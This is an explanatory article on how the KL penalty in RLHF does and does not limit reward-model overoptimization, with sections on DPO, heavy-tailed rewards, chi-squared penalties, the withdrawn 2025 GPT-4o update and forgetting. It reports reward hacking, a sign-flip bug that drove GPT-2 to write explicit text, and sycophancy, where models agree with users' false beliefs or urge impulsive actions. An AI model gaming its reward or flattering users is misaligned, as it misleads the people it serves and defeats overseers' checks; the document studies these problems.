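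OpenAI's human ratings of InstructGPT, which were poor at β = 0 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02, are compatible with this finding if the runs had similar lengths. The policy with no penalty would then have moved furthest from the reference, past the peak in quality, and Gao and colleagues would also expect it to do badly. Testing their claim would require human ratings of an unpenalized policy stopped at the same KL as a penalized one. The summarization results have the same limitation, because Stiennon and colleagues varied the distance by varying β.

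The finding may also not generalize. It comes from one pair of model sizes, with a reward model in place of human raters. Gao and colleagues had seen signs that it was particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. When a reader asked for details in the comments under leogao's online summary of the paper, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the researchers replied that they had some evidence of other settings not producing the result, but had also seen it repeated in other environments. The researcher added that they were less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper.

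The same reader pointed out that the penalized and unpenalized policies must differ, since they received different proxy scores at the same KL. The researcher guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach a given KL and that the extra steps exploit the proxy further. If so, a sufficiently good reward model might eliminate the penalized runs' higher proxy scores. But if the proxy closely matched the gold model, a policy with a higher proxy score would actually be better, and the penalty would improve quality at a given KL. The experiment does not directly support either possibility.

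In the 2026 experiments with reference resets, longer intervals between resets improved the trade-off between divergence and gold reward, which also suggests that how a policy reaches a given KL can matter. PPO's clipping, which slows the growth of the KL, may matter too. Gao and colleagues noted that clipping seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why.

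### Overoptimization in DPO and similar methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO avoids the problem, since it has no separate reward model. Using the Reddit summarization data, they trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each model's summaries beat the original human ones.

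Quality again rose and then fell as the KL grew. At the looser settings, most models did best after a quarter of the training data, then got worse while they continued to diverge from the reference. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference and deteriorated almost at once. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, which has the same general shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the rise and fall more strongly than either formula.

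The researchers compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three use the same quantity z, which is β times the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, but they turn it into a loss in different ways:

| Method | Loss on one pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) |
| IPO | (z − 1)² |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) |

The DPO loss keeps falling as z grows, so training always favors pushing the two answers further apart. IPO's loss is lowest at z = 1 and rises beyond it, which gives a target gap of 10 nats at β = 0.1. For the same β, IPO ended at lower KL divergences than DPO and overoptimized less, and the largest IPO model hardly deteriorated. This is evidence that a better-enforced limit on drift helps, although the loss functions also differed in other ways.

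A tight KL limit did not remove every kind of exploitation. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone predicted its DPO log-ratio better both in smaller models and under a tight KL limit. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features of the data. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization.

Generating new answers during training does not prevent reward-model exploitation if the judge stays fixed. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied online DPO for creative writing, where the policy writes new pairs of stories throughout training and a language model picks the better one. A separate 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold ratings. In one run with β = 0.02, the judge had been trained for the task and reasoned in writing before each verdict. The 4-billion-parameter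 policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. With a version of the same judge that lacked this training, the policy's rating was 542 at that step.

In the same study, judges that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on a fixed test set than judges that reasoned, yet they led to better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers also trained the two types of judge differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how far a developer can safely optimize against a reward model.

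### Why KL is a poor yardstick across methods

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Without a penalty, each PPO step builds on the last, and the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n stays close to the reference model because its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Anthropic's policies could approach 100 nats, which would take about 7 × 10⁴³ samples per prompt by the best-of-n formula.

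Much of that divergence may be unrelated to the reward. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its answers with a certain greeting and the policy comes to use it every time. This change alone adds 4.6 nats to the divergence, more than picking the best of 100 answers would, and may leave quality unchanged. Conversely, Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change in the probabilities can alter behaviour a great deal.

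A KL that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold and reached a higher peak gold score. KL remains useful within a single method and set-up because the gold score peaked at consistent distances.

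### What the penalty buys

If the early-stopping result holds, β selects a point on a curve whose shape depends on the reward model and the training method. Under the best-of-n law, for instance, the highest gain is a²/(4b), where a and b describe the reward model's quality. A well-chosen β can make training settle near the peak, so the developer doesn't have to stop it at the right moment. But finding that β still requires some measure of true quality, because the reward model's score keeps rising past the peak.

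The penalty does not measure how good an answer is, because a likely answer is not necessarily a good one. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often people preferred whichever of two summaries their supervised models rated as more probable. For summaries from policies trained on human feedback, people preferred the more probable one no more than half the time, which is no better than guessing. Their reward models agreed with people 62% of the time.

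Raising the peak takes a better reward model, and more data helps only slowly. Aouad and colleagues extend their ceiling to a reward model that has learned from M comparisons:

gain in reward ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( KL, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain KL, the amount of data becomes the limit, and further divergence adds only risk. Collecting ten times as many comparisons extends the useful KL by about log 10, or 2.3 nats. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, peak quality grew roughly with the square root of log M. Those tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference model, so the 2.3 nats may not carry over to PPO, which uses KL much less efficiently.

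Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons, as Anthropic did roughly every week, can also raise the peak. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model that follows the same law. The gain in gold score then increases by b × d × log k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in practice, where retraining on new human feedback slows overoptimization but the improvements shrink with each iteration.

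## When a small divergence still allows bad behaviour

A policy can behave badly while staying close to the reference model, because the KL penalty depends only on how likely the reference model was to write an answer. OpenAI's researchers ran into this by accident in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 on human judgments of how positive a continuation was when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. The penalty is part of the reward, so that flip alone would have turned it into a bonus for drifting and produced incoherent text. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, and for the penalty the two errors cancelled out. The policy was in effect maximizing:

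−r(x, y) − β × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Ziegler and colleagues had instructed labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if they were cheerful. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it was continuing was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only when it had finished. They later suggested giving every labeler a way to halt training, like the Andon cord that lets workers at Toyota stop the production line.

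The penalty did keep the text fluent. GPT-2 had learned from web pages and books, so it could already write explicit passages. If the reference model writes a certain kind of text with probability q, a policy that writes only that kind, with the same relative probabilities within it, has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from the reference model. The published sentiment runs had a target of 10 nats, which is enough for the policy to write only a kind of text that the reference model writes one time in 22,000.

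### Rare behaviour costs little

Occasional misbehaviour is cheaper still. Suppose the policy devotes a share α of its answers to a kind that the reference model writes with probability q, and otherwise answers as the reference model would. Its KL divergence is:

KL = α × log( α / q ) + (1 − α) × log( (1 − α) / (1 − q) )

With α at 1% and q at one in a billion, this comes to 0.15 nats. Those answers have become ten million times more common, and each has a log-ratio of 16.1 nats. The KL divergence is still small because it averages over all the policy's answers, and those answers make up only 1% of them.

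At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the KL penalty for this change averages 0.003 points per answer. The change therefore raises the objective if the reward model scores the bad answers, which make up 1% of the policy's output, just over 0.3 points higher than the rest. A tester who reads 100 of the policy's answers has a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones.

### Rewards with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that how much reward a policy can gain from such rare answers depends on how often extreme scores occur among the reference model's answers. In the paper, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a score t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

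If the reward is heavy-tailed, they prove, a policy can reach any average reward at any KL divergence above zero, however small. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. Those answers score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average. Suppose the reference model's chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and c is 10:

| Threshold t | Reference's chance of exceeding t | Policy's chance | Gain in average reward | KL (nats) |
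|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | about 15 | 0.02 |

The KL is roughly the policy's chance multiplied by the log of the factor by which that chance has grown. At each step down the table, the chance shrinks tenfold while the log grows only slightly, so the KL approaches zero. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the log grows roughly in proportion to t. The same construction then requires a KL of about 10 nats at any high threshold, and with a normal distribution the required KL rises with the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that under light tails, limiting the KL also limits the average reward.

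When the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the formula for the optimal policy π⋆ does not apply. Its normalizing sum Z is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum, however large β is.

All this concerns the reward model's score. If the answers' true quality is light-tailed and only the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, then as the KL divergence goes to zero, the score can grow without limit while true quality ends up no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the outcome may be no worse than skipping the training. But the same construction works for harm. If a few possible answers are harmful enough to give harm a heavy tail, a tiny KL divergence puts no limit on the average harm.

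The paper also proves that the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and that quality has no upper limit.

Even with heavy tails, the low-KL policies are only some of the policies that score highly, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary penalized training would more likely end up at a large KL. They worry more about a hard cap on KL, or a controller that adjusts β to hold KL at a target, because a policy can still raise its score at a fixed KL by making its exploits more extreme. Developers can prevent this by clipping the scores so that the reward has an upper bound. Clipping works less well when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

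### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then measured the scores of two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but a policy that starts from a chat model rarely writes such strings.

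Sampling reveals little about the far end of a distribution, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with a baseline of 0.33. Its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, or −10 per token. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02 points.

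That 13.35 nats is nearly 90 times the 0.15 in the earlier example, although both policies misbehave 1% of the time. The search found one particular string that the chat model would almost never write. A kind of behaviour, such as flattery or a false claim of having checked a source, covers a vast number of fluent answers, so its total probability is much higher. The penalty is therefore a poor defence against ordinary-looking misconduct, even though it works well against strange strings.

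Two reward models are a small sample, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, but later work suggests the same conclusion. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tests a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, against heavy-tailed rewards. The researchers had to add the heavy tails artificially because widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

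If light-tailed errors were also independent of quality, weakening the penalty should keep improving true quality, but Gao and colleagues saw it peak and then fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, this dependence limits quality even though the reward is right on average. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get none. Very high scores then come almost entirely from errors on answers near the average, so selecting for ever higher scores never yields an answer much more than one standard deviation above average.

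### Chi-squared divergence

If the trouble is that KL averages away rare, large changes, a penalty could weight those changes more heavily. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself where KL averages its logarithm:

χ² = E[ π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1 ], averaged over the policy's answers

| Change in a behaviour's share of answers | KL (nats) | χ² | √χ² |
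|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1 in a thousand to 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 1 in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in a billion to 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 | 316 |

The first two changes produce about the same divergence under either measure. The last produces about eight times as much as the first when measured by KL, and about 1,600 times as much when measured by √χ², which Laidlaw and colleagues penalize.

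They chose it because it gives a guarantee. They assume that the reward being optimized, the proxy, has a correlation κ with the true reward on the reference model's answers. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations on those answers, they prove:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/κ) × [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − κ²) × χ² ) ]

Whenever the bracket is positive, the true reward has improved. At κ = 0.5, the change from one in a billion to 1% makes the subtracted term 274, so the rare answers would have to score more than 27,000 standard deviations above average to offset it. The guarantee holds regardless of how the proxy behaves on unusual answers, but a developer needs some measurement of true quality to estimate κ.

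Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. These are the medians of five runs at the best coefficient for each penalty, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

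Having a penalty mattered far more than which penalty it was. The gap of 0.13 between χ² and KL is smaller than the spread among the KL runs, so the clearer advantage of χ² is that its results varied less. The researchers also found that a policy could exploit the larger reward model with enough training, so that model was an imperfect measure.

Their other experiments produced bigger differences, for a separate reason. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy whose individual doses were close to the reference's still led patients to very different glucose levels, because small changes added up. Penalizing divergence in the states the policy reached, as well as in its actions, worked much better there. For a single chat answer the two penalties are equivalent, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

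Chi-squared divergence also penalizes useful changes heavily. It is at least e^KL − 1, so a policy at 10 nats of KL has a chi-squared divergence of at least 22,000. In the language-model tests, the researchers tried coefficients as low as a ten-thousandth of the proxy's standard deviation. Lambert observes that many alternatives to the KL penalty have appeared in papers, only to be dropped from the next generation of the same models.

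### Limiting a wrong objective

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training over a smaller set of policies still maximizes a faulty reward. This objection is more basic and applies to every penalty of this kind. They call KL control a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without fixing the reward, and they would rather correct the reward.

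For each reward in a plausible range around the reward model's scores, their method measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that reward. Training aims to minimize the largest shortfall. In practice, this adds a bonus to some sampled answers. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and used a separate reward model to judge true quality. At its best point, their method improved on the starting model by 1.43 points, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO.

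None of these runs had a KL term in the training loss, so the experiment does not compare the corrected reward with a KL penalty. The best version of the method does use KL, to set how much less to trust the reward model as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that every method they tested can perform worse once the policy drifts too far, so a corrected reward still needs a limit on drift or early stopping.

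They also supply the best argument for a limit, in the form of a standard inequality that holds for any λ above zero:

average error ≤ (1/λ) × [ KL + log E_ref[ exp( λ × error ) ] ]

The error is the size of the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward. The left side averages it over the policy's answers, and E_ref averages it over the reference model's. If the errors are instead signed and normally distributed on the reference model's answers, with a standard deviation of one point, the square-root ceiling on reward gains applies to them too. The reward model can then overrate the policy's answers by at most 0.55 points on average at 0.15 nats and 4.5 points at 10 nats. With heavy-tailed errors, E_ref is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error, as in catastrophic Goodhart.

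A limit on KL also caps how common any given behaviour can become, but only a tight limit is reassuring. At 0.15 nats, a behaviour that began in one in a billion answers can reach 1% of them, and at 10 nats it can reach about half. Anthropic's 2022 policies typically stayed below 100 nats, a limit loose enough that almost any fluent behaviour could appear in every answer. The reply to Wang and colleagues is therefore correct in principle, but at the divergences developers have reported, the limit rules out very little in the worst case.

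### Sycophancy

One-in-a-billion behaviour makes a vivid example, but faults that the reference model already has are a more practical concern, because they cost so little to amplify. Sycophancy is the best studied. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as agreeing with a user's false belief, and they calculate how much the optimal penalized policy increases it. In terms of odds, their result amounts to:

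new odds of agreeing = reference model's odds × ( m₁ / m₀ )

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its correcting answers. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer half a point higher than every correcting one. At β = 0.5, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e, or 2.72, which raises the agreement rate to about 40%.

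This gives a KL divergence of about 0.1 nats, while agreeing with the false claim every time would give 1.6. The KL is also an average over prompts, so if one prompt in twenty contains a false claim and the policy doesn't change on the others, a model that always agrees has an overall divergence of 0.08 nats.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes when the reference model gives the correct answer a very high probability. If it agrees one time in a million, the same factor of 2.72 raises agreement to only about three in a million. But that protection depends on β. When β is 0.02, the factor is about 72 billion, so agreement would stay rare only because training stops well short of the optimum.

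The extra reward for agreeing comes from the human comparisons. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a reward model that fits people's preferences perfectly, it depends on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning against a correcting one. People can therefore favour agreement in most pairs without the reward model favouring it on average. If agreeing answers win 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11, and the reward model will on average score corrections higher.

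To measure how often reward models favour agreement over correction, researchers took factual questions and either added a user's wrong guess or had the user challenge a first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

They then applied best-of-N sampling. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than its paired supervised model. These tests support the predicted direction well, but they are weaker evidence about the size of the effect in penalized training because the researchers did not vary β.

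A larger β makes the shift smaller without changing which answers the reward model scores higher. On the 60–70% of prompts where corrections score higher, it also makes the improvement smaller. At a small β, however, the exponential weights the highest scores heavily, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can make m₁ larger than m₀ even on a prompt where corrections score higher on average. Raising β could then reverse the direction of the shift.

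Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

deduction = β × log( m₁ / m₀ ), or zero if that is negative

In the example this is half a point, exactly the unearned advantage, and agreement stays at 20%. The resulting policy is the closest in KL to the ordinary optimum among all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model. The proposal remains theoretical. It would need a reliable detector of agreement during training, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also wouldn't reduce agreement below the reference model's 20%.

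### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

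Besides agreeing with users on facts, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This behaviour fits the broader definition of sycophancy in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

OpenAI trains these updates with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

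Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings produce more sycophantic rewards than independent labelling does, because a user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They have not tested the conjecture, but it is consistent with OpenAI's remark that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

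OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. Automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a KL penalty, a reference model or any measure of divergence, so the incident is not evidence that a penalty failed. OpenAI may have used no penalty at that stage, a weak one, or one that worked as intended and allowed a change that incurred only a small penalty. The supervised model could also have been more agreeable before reinforcement learning began. To distinguish between these possibilities, we would need that model's rate of agreement, which the accounts also omit, and the final policy's divergence from it on the affected prompts.

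## Forgetting and lost abilities

Training a model on human preferences can weaken abilities that the preference data barely cover. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and also the alignment tax when it comes from training a model to behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues wanted this tax to be low, because a high one would give people a reason to keep using unaligned models that are better at some tasks.

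OpenAI tested the KL penalty as a remedy for lost abilities, but another method worked better. The penalty seems like a natural choice because it keeps the policy close to a model that still has those abilities.

### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI ran its models on public benchmarks. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in each prompt. The last column is for PPO-ptx, OpenAI's name for PPO with pretraining text mixed in:

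| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, passages that need some arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether a conclusion follows from a passage (% correct) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

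Even with the KL penalty at its usual strength, PPO lowered the model's F1 score on SQuADv2 by almost 18 points and its BLEU score on translation by 13. F1 measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, and BLEU compares a translation with a reference translation. Other scores rose, including the one on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The share of answers that were both true and informative went from 25% for GPT-3 to 75% after PPO.

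Supervised fine-tuning had already caused some of the losses, including a drop of about 5 points on translation. The SFT column only roughly shows where PPO started, because OpenAI began PPO from a separate SFT model.

Some of the loss may also come from a change of style. The expected answer to one DROP question, about the second-largest age group in a city, is "25 to 44". A model that gave the same answer in a twelve-word sentence would be right but would score only about 40 out of 100. PPO lost little or nothing on HellaSwag and RTE, where wording doesn't matter because the questions are multiple-choice. OpenAI did not test this explanation, and it fits the translation scores less well.

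### Mixing in pretraining text

PPO-ptx adds a third term to the penalized objective:

J(π) + γ × E[ log π(z) ], averaged over passages z of pretraining text

The new term is the ordinary pretraining objective. Each update multiplies the gradient from pretraining passages by γ = 27.8 and adds it to the PPO gradient. OpenAI used eight passages for every answer the policy wrote, or about two million over a full run.

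Adding pretraining text to PPO training, a method called PPO-ptx, restored performance on SQuADv2 and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP and translation stayed somewhat below GPT-3's. Scores recovered less when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO-ptx model 15.2. Labelers liked the PPO and PPO-ptx models' answers about equally. OpenAI calls the PPO-ptx model InstructGPT.

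The added text made the models less truthful. The largest model's TruthfulQA score fell from 75% to 69%, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 52% to 29%. Web text contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, so training on more of it may have revived them.

### Raising β a hundredfold

A stronger KL penalty would have been simpler, since it needs no pretraining data. OpenAI tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by removing the pretraining term and training policies with β values up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. For these runs the reference was the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model, so the penalty pulled the policy towards a model that still had all its abilities.

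Even at β = 2.0, performance on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward-model score fell sharply. Using the SFT model as the reference gave similar results. By contrast, setting γ to 20 or more reversed the regressions in a model of the same size, with a modest drop in reward.

A KL penalty that uses the SFT model as its reference cannot bring back an ability that the SFT model lacks. At 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored 58.9 on SQuADv2, the SFT baseline 46.6 and the PPO model 48.1, so most of the loss may have come before reinforcement learning. This doesn't explain why the penalty also fails when GPT-3 is the reference. PPO may have been too slow to pull the policy all the way back to GPT-3, but the more basic problem is where the penalty measures drift.

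### Inputs that the penalty never sees

The penalty is averaged over the training prompts, so it measures change only on those prompts. InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Only 2.6% of prompts asked questions to be answered from a supplied text, the type closest to the SQuADv2 benchmark. But the network uses the same weights for every input, so an update that improves its answers to customers can also change how it translates French.

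If translation requests make up one prompt in 10,000, a drift of 50 nats on those requests adds only 0.005 nats to the average KL, which lowers the average reward by 0.0001 points at the default β. If the training set contains no such requests, the drift adds no penalty. A larger β mainly restrains the policy on customers' prompts, where the useful changes happen, which is why the reward fell. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of inputs, and the added term penalizes the policy directly for predicting that text less well.

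*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that shows which divergence matters:

change in score on an old task ≤ B × √( H × KL_old / 2 )

Here B is the range of possible scores, H is the length of an answer in tokens, and KL_old is the average divergence per token between the old policy and the new one, measured on text the old policy generates for the old task. For 100-token answers scored from 0 to 1, a divergence of 0.0002 nats per token limits the change to 0.1. The usual penalty in GRPO is measured on the new task's prompts, so it can prevent forgetting only if the old and new data are similar. The paper adds that penalizing KL_old directly is impractical in large-scale training because of the computation required and because developers may not be allowed to keep the old data.

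### Drift on the new task as a predictor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that divergence on the new task was a fairly good guide to forgetting, although the previous argument implies it should be a poor one. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning. They then measured how much each language model had lost on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag and a coding test.

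At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had forgotten much less. Their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed, although Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they built a much smaller problem. A simple network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and they then trained it further on the digits alone. Naming any even digit counted as correct for an even one, so many different policies could solve the task. They compared several measures by how much of the variation in forgetting each explained (R², where 1 is a perfect fit):

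| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ trained), on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ original), on the new task | 0.93 |
| Size of the change in the weights (three versions) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The often-quoted R² of 0.96, cited in Lambert's lecture, for example, comes from this toy problem. For the language models, R² was 0.71.

The best predictor of forgetting is the reverse of the KL divergence that RLHF penalizes. The two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the toy problem, but they differ when a model nearly stops giving answers it used to give, because the RLHF penalty hardly increases in that case.

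### Why reinforcement learning drifts less

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current policy. Suppose the original network, given an image of a 4, assigns a probability of 0.5 to the label "4", 0.1 to "0", and the remaining 0.4 to the odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards both even labels. The nearest solution raises their probabilities in proportion, to 0.83 and 0.17, which is 0.51 nats from the original. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network to copy the labels the developer supplies. In one of the datasets Shenfeld and colleagues used, every even digit had the label "0", and a network that learns this ends up 2.30 nats from the original.

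"RL's Razor" proves that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct policy closest to its starting point, even without a KL penalty. In an experiment with handwritten digits, supervised fine-tuning on the closest correct set of labels, which had to be calculated, made the network forget even less than reinforcement learning did. This shows that the algorithm itself does not protect old abilities.

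Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion and tested the penalty directly. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on instruction following (the IFEval benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). They then measured the average loss on the other tasks, on MATH and on two safety tests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

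| Trained on | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere with SFT | Gain with GRPO | Loss elsewhere with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a small improvement. Chat ability followed the same pattern. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.6% before training on the puzzle, and afterward it was 42.0% with GRPO and 0% with SFT.

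Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. When they removed the penalty by setting β to 0, the balance between gains and losses stayed about the same, except in Llama models trained on IFEval, where the penalty seemed to matter. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE reduced the gains but kept forgetting low. Supervised fine-tuning also caused far less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. The runs with little forgetting all used on-policy data.

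A theoretical paper, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), compares forgetting in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by modelling the policy as a mixture of old and new behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero. If a fraction λ of the data is old, the share of old behaviour ends up at λ. KL-regularized reinforcement learning can keep the old behaviour without old data, but the proof assumes that the target policy includes that behaviour.

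### A predictor is not always a cure

KL has a mixed record as a predictor of forgetting outside the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(original ‖ trained) and forgetting. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU with answers from a larger model, the KL was 9.2 nats and scores outside MMLU fell by 11.9 points. Training on the model's own original answers lowered those scores more, by 14.0 points, even though the KL was only 3.0 nats. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each figure comes from only six training runs.

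Still, the studies conflict less than they seem to. Divergence on the new task predicts forgetting mostly when very different kinds of training are compared. Supervised fine-tuning on outside answers, for example, tends to change the network a lot, which both raises the divergence and damages old abilities. Reducing the divergence on the new task therefore doesn't necessarily restore those abilities. In the GRPO runs, the policy had drifted little and lost little ability, so there was little for a penalty to prevent. In OpenAI's β = 2.0 test, the model had lost ability, but the penalty was applied to different prompts from those where the loss appeared.

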